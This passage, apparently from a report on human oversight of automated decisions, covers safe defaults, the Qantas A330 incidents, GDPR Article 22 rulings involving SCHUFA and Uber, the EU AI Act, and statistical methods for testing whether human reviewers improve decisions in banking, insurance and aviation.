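Checking results is the most direct way to find such errors, but it takes longer. After the pandemic survey, the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* called for more continuous monitoring in place of one-off tests. To find the errors, a bank still has to wait for customers to report fraud or have analysts investigate a random sample of payments that the model approved with high confidence.

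### Safe defaults

Some failures will go undetected, so designers also have to choose a safe default, which is what the system does when neither the machine nor a person has reached a reliable decision.

| Default | Example | When it works well | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand back control | The autopilot disconnects | A person has time and reliable information | The person may not understand the fault |
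| Hold | A bank delays a payment | A short delay does little harm | The hold may end before anyone has checked |
| Pay provisionally | A bank credits a disputed amount while it investigates | The customer needs the money soon | The bank may not recover a payment it did not owe |
| Continue in a reduced mode | Flight computers drop some protections | The process cannot stop | The fault may affect the functions that remain |

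Designers can easily specify that a machine should hand control back to a person, but this can leave the person with a problem the machine could not solve. Handing back control works better at a bank's fraud desk than in a cockpit because an analyst can usually keep the payment on hold while investigating.

The safety of a hold depends on what happens when it expires. The A330's 1.2-second memory was a kind of hold, and it failed because the software accepted the next reading without checking it. In the simulation of Brazil's Pix payments, a suspicious transfer went through if no analyst reached it in time. The ATSB (2011) reports that the redesigned A330 software has no 1.2-second hold. It checks the sensors for consistency in other ways and rejects a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack readings become erratic.

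Paying provisionally protects an honest customer from the delay. US rules on disputed electronic payments generally give a bank up to 45 days to investigate, instead of ten business days, if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. Whether paying provisionally is the best default depends on the likely losses. Suppose a customer disputes a $400 payment, the claim has a probability q of being invalid, and the bank recovers half the money from invalid claims. Paying immediately costs the bank an average of q × $200. If waiting costs an honest customer $100 in late fees and hardship, withholding the money costs customers an average of (1 − q) × $100. Paying is better when q is below one third. A wave of fraud could push q above one third, as Bank of America argued about pandemic benefits, but the bank would need evidence about the current claims to know whether it had.

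An aircraft in flight needs a default that keeps it flying. During the second Qantas dive, accumulated faults switched the A330 to alternate law, a reduced mode without stall protection. Stall protection was one of two functions that had pushed the nose down in the first dive. The other function still caused the second dive, but the elevators moved about 6 degrees instead of 10. A reduced mode works best if it also stops using the suspect data, which the A330's computers had not yet done.

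### When people are outside their experience too

All these defaults eventually rely on a person, who may never have seen the problem before. The Qantas crew had no procedure for this fault. The same unit had failed in a similar way on the same aircraft in 2006, but without causing a dive.

Before the first dive, the crew saw a message about the faulty unit's inertial data, such as pitch and roll, which the unit had correctly marked as invalid. The unit was still marking most of its false air data as valid, and no message suggested a problem with the flight controls. Eight days after the accident, Airbus told A330 crews to switch off both parts of a unit if they saw that message. With this instruction, the Qantas crew might have prevented both dives. After a similar fault on another Qantas A330 that December, Airbus had to revise the procedure so that the false data no longer reached other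 systems.

After the second dive, warnings appeared faster than the pilots could deal with them, and false stall and overspeed alarms kept sounding. The aircraft was in alternate law, but the pilots thought it was in direct law because it had stopped trimming itself. They were able to find reliable instruments without diagnosing the fault, because the captain had noticed that his speed and altitude readings were fluctuating while the other instruments were steady. He flew by the standby instruments and left the autopilot off. The aircraft landed about 50 minutes after the first dive, and the ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

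Reviewers at banks and insurers may have no equivalent of a standby instrument. An analyst's sense of normal spending was formed in much the same period that the model's training data covers. The retailer's analysts hardly adjusted to a different rate of fraud, so analysts may also be slow to adjust when customers' habits change. A doctor reviewing claims may never have treated a patient with the rare disease in the file. Learning to defer does not solve this, because it uses past records to predict who will be right, and those records contain little information about a new kind of case.

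A reviewer can still get information from elsewhere, by calling the customer or asking a specialist. During the pandemic, analysts also knew that the shops had closed, which a model trained on the previous year's payments did not take into account. This knowledge was probably more useful to the managers who set the alert thresholds than to analysts working through the queue, because one threshold change could release thousands of honest payments at once.

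## What the law counts as human involvement and who is held responsible

Most laws on automated decisions focus on the individual case and depend on whether a person really took part in deciding it. But a manager who changes an alert threshold may affect more customers than any analyst does.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated processing of personal data by any technology, from a short list of rules to a neural network. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a ban with exceptions, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

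A company may automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as an example of what a law might authorize. Under any of these exceptions, the person must still be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. A bank can therefore comply by involving a person in the decision, or by deciding automatically under an exception and offering an appeal. Health insurers are more restricted because they may not base an automated decision on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

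The leading case on what counts as a decision is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

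The court disagreed. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the court reasoned, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to give her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

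A company that sells fraud scores to banks, or predictions to insurers, could be in SCHUFA's position if its customers nearly always follow them. The decision must still affect the person significantly. Declining one card payment will often be too minor to count, but closing the account would probably count.

The court gave no percentage for "strongly," and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous evidence. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases, which could reflect either blind trust or an accurate system.

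In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the proposal would let a company automate a decision even where a person could have made it. By March 2026 a draft compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposed the rewrite.

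### What Uber's reviewers had done

Nobody claimed that a person had helped to calculate OQ's score. In a Dutch case about drivers accused of fraud, Uber said that two of its employees had reviewed each decision.

Uber told four drivers that it was permanently deactivating their accounts, but gave three of them no details of what they had supposedly done. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software looked for fraud using dozens of rules and that members of a risk team then considered other facts and circumstances under internal protocols. Deactivation required two employees to agree, according to De Clercq, another law firm. The district court relied on Uber's explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention."

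In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team in Kraków had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided what to do. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the three decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act," as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023).

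The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before the deactivation, which made it plausible that a person had been involved.

The district court accepted a description of how reviews were supposed to work, while the appeal court, assessing the same procedure, wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in each case. Uber's requirement for two employees resembles the "four-eyes principle" that the EDPS recommends, but a second reviewer adds little if both see only the software's findings. An interview can bring in facts the software lacked, but it is limited evidence of a proper review because the employee can ignore the answers. The ruling did not establish that the three drivers were innocent.

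Uber also refused to explain its fraud checks, arguing that the information would help people evade them. The concern is reasonable, but the court found that it did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for not complying with the appeal ruling, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions.

A much larger penalty followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with complaints from French drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, says that Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud with a "complete absence of human intervention." The suspensions took place between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's systems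 looked for behavior such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips the driver did not mean to complete.

The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and says only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. It says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, and it is appealing the fine.

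Banks have reason to watch that appeal. The authority treated even temporary suspensions as significant decisions because the drivers could not earn money in the meantime. A bank that automatically freezes the account where someone receives their wages may find it hard to argue that the freeze falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

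Since February 2026, companies in the UK may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A purely symbolic review can make a decision unlawful in the EU, but in the UK it usually means the company must give the customer these safeguards. A British bank therefore has less reason to pay people to approve decisions they have not examined, but its customers depend more on appeals.

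Appeals help only people who know about them. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority did not know they had a right to human intervention.

Regulators broadly agree on what a real review involves. In guidance on AI that predates the 2025 Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available data and any other relevant factors, and that they need the authority and competence to reject it. Routinely applying the recommendation does not count as a real review. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch authority likewise said that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. US state laws that ban AI as the "sole basis" for denying a health claim specify less about what a review must involve.

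### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes into more detail about oversight, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
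- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A dispute can last longer than that. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, took almost ten months to clear Grant Bauserman of fraud.

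These duties reach surprisingly little of the automation in banking, insurance and aviation.

| Use of AI | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring people's creditworthiness | High-risk |
| Detecting financial fraud | Excluded from the credit-scoring category |
| Pricing or assessing risk for life and health insurance | High-risk |
| Pricing motor and property insurance | Not on the high-risk list |
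| Handling claims for a private insurer | Not on the high-risk list |
| Deciding on public benefits, or reclaiming them, for a public authority | High-risk |
| Flying an aircraft | Mainly left to aviation law |

The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably would not have covered Cigna's list of matching codes or Bank of America's filter with three fraud indicators. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

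The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring now begin on December 2, 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices begin on August 2, 2028, and systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030.

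Article 22 is more useful than the AI Act to Europeans when an automated system blocks their bank account or denies their insurance claim. It is already in force, and it covers the fraud checks and claims decisions that the AI Act leaves off its high-risk list.

### Separate rules for aircraft

The AI Act can still influence aviation law. EU lawmakers added the same paragraph to seven articles on aviation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). When the Commission adopts rules under these articles for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. The aviation authorities keep their powers to certify products and enforce the rules. Article 14 of the AI Act may therefore affect cockpit design, but only through aviation rules.

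EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. The agency sorts AI systems into three levels by how they share work with people. At level 1 the AI assists a person, for example by suggesting a route. At level 2 the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions while the person supervises. Level 3 systems act with little or no supervision. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2.

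In 2024 guidance that led up to the proposal, EASA asked developers to define the conditions a system is meant to work in and to monitor whether its inputs stay within them. It also asked that the system give the crew explanations they can use in the time available. These measures address the failures described in the previous section more directly than a general duty of oversight does, because a warning about unusual inputs can reach the crew before the output looks wrong.

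EASA wrote this guidance for systems that learn from data. Existing autopilots and flight control computers follow rules engineers specified, so they remain under ordinary certification. The same would apply to MCAS on the 737 MAX.

### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

The EDPS's 2025 paper explains why an arrangement that formally satisfies these laws may still fail, though it does not interpret the laws themselves. It lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight. The two about the technology are that it will encounter only the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand an unusual case to a person. Babylon Health's symptom checker, used in a British health service, sometimes missed signs of a heart attack instead of passing the patient to a doctor.

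Another seven assumptions concern how people and machines work together. Organizations assume that a machine's output does not affect a reviewer's judgment, and that a decision stops being automated once someone supervises it. They assume reviewers have the authority to disagree and the tools to act on it. They also expect a person and a machine to do better together, explanations to improve oversight, and oversight to make up for a defective system. The experiments with fraud analysts and doctors have already cast doubt on several of these assumptions.

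Staff can have formal authority to override an automated decision but little practical ability to do so, as happened in Poland's employment service. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

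The last three assumptions are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but under their targets they were rewarded for issuing many, and a large number went out without proper review. In an EU Joint Research Centre study with 1,400 professionals, people overseeing AI in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

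The EDPS adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024) for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override when appropriate, and "fitting intentions," meaning a commitment to reducing risks for the people affected. The EDPS adds that organizations, not individual reviewers, should provide these conditions.

### Five questions about a reviewer

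The laws and guidance overlap enough to yield a short practical test. An organization that relies on human review should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

- Authority: can the reviewer change the result without needing permission or risking a penalty for doing so?
- Competence: does the reviewer know the subject and the system's usual mistakes?
- Information: can the reviewer see the evidence behind the output and look for facts the system did not have?
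- Time: is there enough of it to examine that evidence in an ordinary case?
- Record: can the organization show afterwards what the reviewer looked at and why they agreed or disagreed?

A reviewer who lacks any of the first four may add nothing. Cigna's medical directors had the authority and medical training to reject a denial, but lacked the information and time. The employee in Allianz's Nemo project has the authority to refuse a payment but may see only a summary.

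The time reviewers have for each decision gets the least attention in the legal texts, although an outsider can estimate it from the number of reviewers and decisions. The EDPS does say that organizations should give reviewers enough time, and that judging whether a photograph shows a traffic offense takes longer than confirming that it shows a person driving.

Uber's reviewers might have investigated the three drivers carefully, but Uber lost its case because it could not show that they had. The GDPR requires a company to demonstrate that it complies, so missing evidence counts against the company.

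The list leaves out intentions because an inspector cannot observe them, while targets and penalties are easier to check. If a manager marks reviewers down for disagreeing with the software, the reviewers lack the authority to override it, even if their job description allows them to.

### The moral crumple zone

Whether a person had the authority, information and time to override an automated decision also affects who should take the blame for a mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people tend to blame the human operator nearest to an accident, even when that person had little control over the automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the operator similarly protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

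Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France 447. The EDPS quotes her as writing that expecting people to jump into an emergency at the last minute "detracts from, rather than enhances, human performance." The EDPS similarly objects to the phrase "pilot error," which can hide poor training, confusing displays or pressure from the employer. It wants investigators to ask first why a system let alerts pile up, and then why one person missed an alert.

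A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a good test of Elish's claim. A self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian crossing at night. The safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but according to the EDPS she was watching a television show on her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime, and in 2020 they charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

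The NTSB's findings support part of Elish's argument. The software detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as one. Uber had disabled the car maker's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB criticized Uber for doing too little to counter the complacency people develop when they watch automation that usually works. Bainbridge had described that problem 35 years earlier, so a company could have foreseen it.

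The NTSB found, though, that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The driver in this case had the brake, the authority to use it and a clear instruction to watch the road, which is more than Cigna's doctors or Michigan's claims staff had. It was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. Elish's argument applies better to how Uber was treated. The company had designed a job that people do badly and removed two of the safeguards, yet it faced no criminal charge. It did settle with members of the victim's family, so the driver took the criminal blame but not the whole financial cost.

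In the case of Bank of America's fraud filter, by contrast, regulators penalized the bank itself. No employee had made a separate decision on most of the rejected theft reports, so no one close to the mistake could be blamed. If an investigator had clicked to confirm each rejection, the cardholders would have been no better off, but the bank could have argued that its staff had decided every case.

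That defense worked for Uber in the district court but failed on appeal. The appeal court asked what the reviewers had actually done, which made it harder for a company to defend itself by pointing to human reviewers. Under Article 22, the company also remains responsible for the decision, so it cannot pass a fine on to the analyst who approved it.

Individual liability still makes sense for people who control the conditions of review. In 2020, FinCEN fined U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 for his part in the bank's failure to prevent money laundering. He was senior enough to press for more investigators and looser limits on alerts, whereas the investigators could only review the alerts that reached them.

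## Measuring whether human override improves decisions

Human reviewers can make decisions worse even when they have authority, information and time. To find out whether they help, an organization has to compare the decisions after review with those the automated system would have made alone.

The override rate, the share of the machine's decisions that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but on its own it is a poor guide to whether overrides improve decisions. The bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode 18 percent of their algorithm's recommendations, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges overrode about 25 percent of another tool's recommendations. Relying on that tool alone would have produced worse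 decisions than the judges made, partly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have caused no trouble if released.

### Corrected and spoiled decisions

Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. Reviewers correct 60 percent of the wrong decisions, or 300, but they also wrongly change 4 percent of the 9,500 right ones, or 380. That leaves 500 − 300 + 380 = 580 errors, so accuracy falls from 95.0 to 94.2 percent.

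The reviewers made 680 overrides, a rate of 6.8 percent. Accuracy would have risen to 98.2 percent if those overrides had included all 500 of the machine's errors, and fallen to 88.2 percent if they had included none.

Let e be the machine's error rate, h the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and g the share of its right decisions that they spoil. Review corrects e × h of all cases and spoils (1 − e) × g, so it improves accuracy only if

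e × h > (1 − e) × g

Dividing by (1 − e) gives the highest spoiling rate that reviewers can have before they do more harm than good:

| Machine's error rate | Highest spoiling rate if reviewers correct 60% of errors | If they correct 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.09% |

When only two decisions are possible, this means more than half of all overrides must be right. In the example, only 300 of 680 overrides, or 44 percent, were right. An organization can therefore learn whether review improves accuracy by checking a random sample of overrides. To learn how many errors the reviewers missed, it also has to check a sample of the decisions they did not override.

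The test gets harder to pass as machines improve. If the machine's error rate fell to 1 percent and the reviewers performed as before, they would correct 60 errors but spoil 396 right decisions, and accuracy would fall from 99.0 to 95.6 percent. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower h.

Reviewing fewer cases can solve this. Suppose 400 of the original 500 errors are among the 1,000 cases where the machine's confidence is lowest. If the same reviewers review only those cases and perform as before, they correct 240 errors and wrongly overturn 24 correct decisions, and accuracy rises to 97.2 percent.

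Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found a large loss of accuracy in an experiment with 373 members of the public. Participants read statements, possibly distorted to get more money from an insurer, about events such as surgery or a car accident. They saw an AI's judgment of whether each statement was true, on a scale that also showed its confidence, and then gave their own. The researchers made up the AI's judgments to control how often they were right.

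They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would score as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. For a version of the AI that was right 89 percent of the time, this chance fell from 90 percent to 76 percent after people adjusted its judgments. For a version that was barely better than guessing, people's adjustments made no significant difference.

Participants disagreed most with the AI when it was confident that someone was lying, partly because an extreme judgment on the scale leaves more room to disagree. But they disagreed less with equally confident judgments that a statement was true, so they seem to have been reluctant to call someone a liar. Claims investigators might do better because, unlike the participants, they can ask for records.

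### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every error equally. Suppose the 10,000 decisions in the example are proposed denials of treatment. To use invented figures, a wrongful denial does $2,000 of harm to a patient on average, and approving treatment that the plan does not cover costs the insurer $500. The reviewers prevent 300 × $2,000 = $600,000 of harm and cause 380 × $500 = $190,000 of unnecessary spending. The net benefit is $410,000, or $41 per case, so review is worthwhile if it costs less than that, even though it lowers accuracy.

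If correcting an error saves B dollars, spoiling a right decision costs C and each review costs r, review pays when

e × h × B > (1 − e) × g × C + r

The total can also hide differences between groups. Lee and colleagues cite a study of the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, where workers using their own judgment reduced a racial gap in investigations to 9 percent, from 20 percent under the algorithm alone. They also cite Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode a recommended default more harshly for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. An organization should therefore calculate the effect of overrides separately for each affected group.

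### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Organizations rarely know e, h or g, so outsiders often look at appeals. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the latest full counts for private Medicare plans. Insurers partly or fully denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7 percent of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed.

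KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer but less complete figures for 2025. The six largest insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and overturned 67 percent of appealed denials. KFF weighted these averages by enrollment because insurers did not have to publish the number of requests or appeals. The difference from 2024 may therefore come from the method.

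Insurers overturned 80.7 percent of the denials that patients appealed in 2024, but this does not mean that the same share of all denials were mistakes. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115 and insurers overturned 93. Nobody reconsidered the 885 that were not appealed. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all 885 were right, to 97.8 percent, if none were.

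As with Michigan's fraud findings, the appealed cases are unlikely to be typical. Some appeals succeed because the doctor sends in missing paperwork, so the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available. Insurers may also have their own reasons to reverse a denial. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating.

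KFF's figures for care after a hospital stay come from the health department's inspector general, HHS OIG. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials overturned | All denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

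Overturn rates on appeal differ greatly between the categories, but insurers reversed a similar share of all denials in each. The 95 percent rate is still a good reason to investigate. The HHS inspector general concluded in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that some patients had been refused necessary care. The overturn rate on appeal was 97 percent for denials by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, though the figures do not show whether that tool played a part.

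### Random audits

An auditor can avoid the bias in appeals by choosing cases at random. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022) examined a random sample of 247 eligible denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the denials against Medicare's rules. If a case depended on medical necessity, a physician read the record, and a panel of three had to agree before the auditors counted the treatment as necessary.

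The auditors estimated that 13.3 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules (95 percent confidence interval, 8.9 to 19.3 percent). In 2014–16, insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials that people appealed, so the appeal results exaggerated the error rate. The insurers reversed only about a fifth of the wrongful denials within three months.

AHIP, the insurers' trade group, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). If insurers deny 5 percent of requests and 13 percent of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about 0.7 percent of all requests. That share is small, but the inspector general projected about 85,000 wrongful denials a year at these insurers.

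The audit's results also depended on what counted as an error. Some insurers required an X-ray before an MRI, which Medicare's rules do not, and the inspector general could not tell whether Medicare's administrators allowed such extra conditions. Because the auditors looked only at denials, they could not estimate how many approvals were wrong. An insurer auditing its own reviewers should include approvals and hide the original decision from the auditors.

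The main resource needed is expert time. Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many cases, and measuring an error rate of 1 percent to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 cases. But reviewing one case can reveal a fault that affects many others. In a parallel sample of denied payments, one insurer traced a mistake to faulty programming that may have affected 163 more payment requests.

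Auditors have to read private medical records. They should not leave a patient with a denial they know is wrong. The inspector general collected the files three months after the denials, which could be too late for someone who needed a scan. An insurer can audit a sample of denials before it sends the letters.

### Releasing a few blocked payments

Auditing records works less well for blocked payments, since a bank may never learn which ones were legitimate. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

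A bank can observe the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block. Suppose it would block 2,000 payments a day but approves one in 100 of them. If half of the 20 approved payments are fraudulent and each of those costs the bank $500, the test costs $5,000 a day. After 30 days the bank has 600 outcomes, enough to estimate the share of legitimate payments among those it would block to within about four percentage points.

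A company can reduce the cost by releasing a smaller share of the riskiest payments, say one in 500, and one in 50 of the rest. It then estimates the totals by counting each released payment as 500 payments if it came from the riskiest group and as 50 otherwise.

A bank that releases suspicious payments to learn whether they are fraudulent knowingly exposes customers to crime. It should cover their losses immediately and limit the size of the payments. It should never release a payment that the law requires it to stop, or one that would send someone's savings to a suspected scammer. Excluding these payments means the bank learns nothing about them. Some of the money it does release will still reach criminals, even if every customer gets a refund. Phoning a random sample of customers whose payments were blocked is safer, but some will not answer, and scam victims may insist that the payment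 is genuine.

### Planted errors

An organization can estimate h by planting errors, which can also help train reviewers. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, h is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The organization can estimate g in the same way, using cases that the machine is known to have decided correctly.

The result of a test with planted errors applies only to the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. It may also be too optimistic, because planting errors makes them more common, which may make reviewers more alert. If the machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases and planted errors add another 2 percent, reviewers see three times as many errors as usual.

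Ethical limits are strict when the cases involve real people waiting for a decision. Lee and colleagues used two equally accurate models in their admissions experiment because they thought it unethical to show officers a deliberately less accurate score for a live applicant. Their design can measure how much a score sways reviewers, but not whether reviewers catch errors. To test that, an insurer or bank can give reviewers closed files with known outcomes, disguised as new ones.

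Reviewers should know that some cases are tests. If managers punish individuals for failing them, reviewers may protect themselves by overruling the machine too often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, and making sure overriding it does not harm their careers.

### Randomized comparisons

The most direct test is to randomly assign cases to the machine alone or to the machine plus a reviewer. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, ran an online experiment of this kind with 292 people. Some participants had to accept a recommendation as it stood, while others could adjust it. People were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its recommendations, but the decisions became less accurate. Participants were also less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

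A bank can run such a test without releasing any blocked payments. Suppose it divides 100,000 mildly suspicious payments into two random groups:

| | Machine alone | Machine plus reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Approved | 45,000 | 45,300 |
| Approved, later found fraudulent | 500 | 450 |
| Approved and honest | 44,500 | 44,850 |

Random division gives both groups about the same number of honest payments. The second group had 350 more honest payments approved, so it must have had about 350 fewer blocked. It also had 50 fewer frauds approved. The reviewers therefore prevented about 400 errors, although the bank still does not know how many honest payments were blocked in either group. The calculation relies on customers reporting fraud equally well in both groups.

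Ben-Michael and colleagues used the same logic in Dane County, but there a judge decided every case and was shown the tool's recommendation in a random subset of cases. Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate did not change. An insurer could use this design where it can't have a machine-alone group because the law requires a doctor to decide every denial. The researchers also show how to calculate upper and lower limits on the difference between human and machine performance.

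Short trials can mislead because reviewers change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first using a tool from the effect of getting used to it. Suppose reviewers make errors in 10 percent of cases without a tool, 7 percent when they first get it and 9 percent after six months. A one-day trial would find an improvement of three percentage points, but after six months the improvement would be only one point.

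To measure both effects, Wang and Baiocchi would have some reviewers use the tool throughout, some never use it, and others start or stop at different times. The reviewers who stop can show whether relying on the tool has weakened their skills, as Bainbridge predicted. Dividing cases within each reviewer's workload would make these effects harder to measure, because using the tool on one case can change how the reviewer judges the next. Wang and Baiocchi's design is better, but it needs more reviewers and more time, so it may be too expensive for a small insurer.

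Any randomized trial gives some people a process that may turn out to be worse. That is easier to justify when the organization does not know which process is better, everyone can still appeal, and the organization has agreed in advance to stop the trial if one group does much worse.

### Simulator sessions

An airline cannot randomly cause faults on passenger flights, so it has to test crews in a simulator. The tests need to include the kind of realistic alerts that Boeing left out when it tested MCAS.

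A small test leaves a lot of doubt even if every crew passes. If 20 crews all handle a fault correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 crews without a failure. Testing that many crews on one fault takes a lot of simulator time, so manufacturers also need designs that remain safe when a crew responds badly.

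Pilots should agree beforehand to sessions that include unannounced emergencies, and be able to discuss them afterwards. The airline should not use the test results in decisions about their careers, since pilots already avoid practicing manual flying for fear of what the flight data will show. Banks can hold similar sessions by replaying a past surge of alerts with the usual number of analysts on duty.

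### Warning signs

These tests take time, and some problems are visible without them. Mello and colleagues advise insurers to look beyond decision speed and denial rates. Each of these signs is a reason to run a proper test:

- Review times are too short to read a file, as with the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors spent on each PXDX denial.
- Reviewers see only a summary prepared by the software they are checking.
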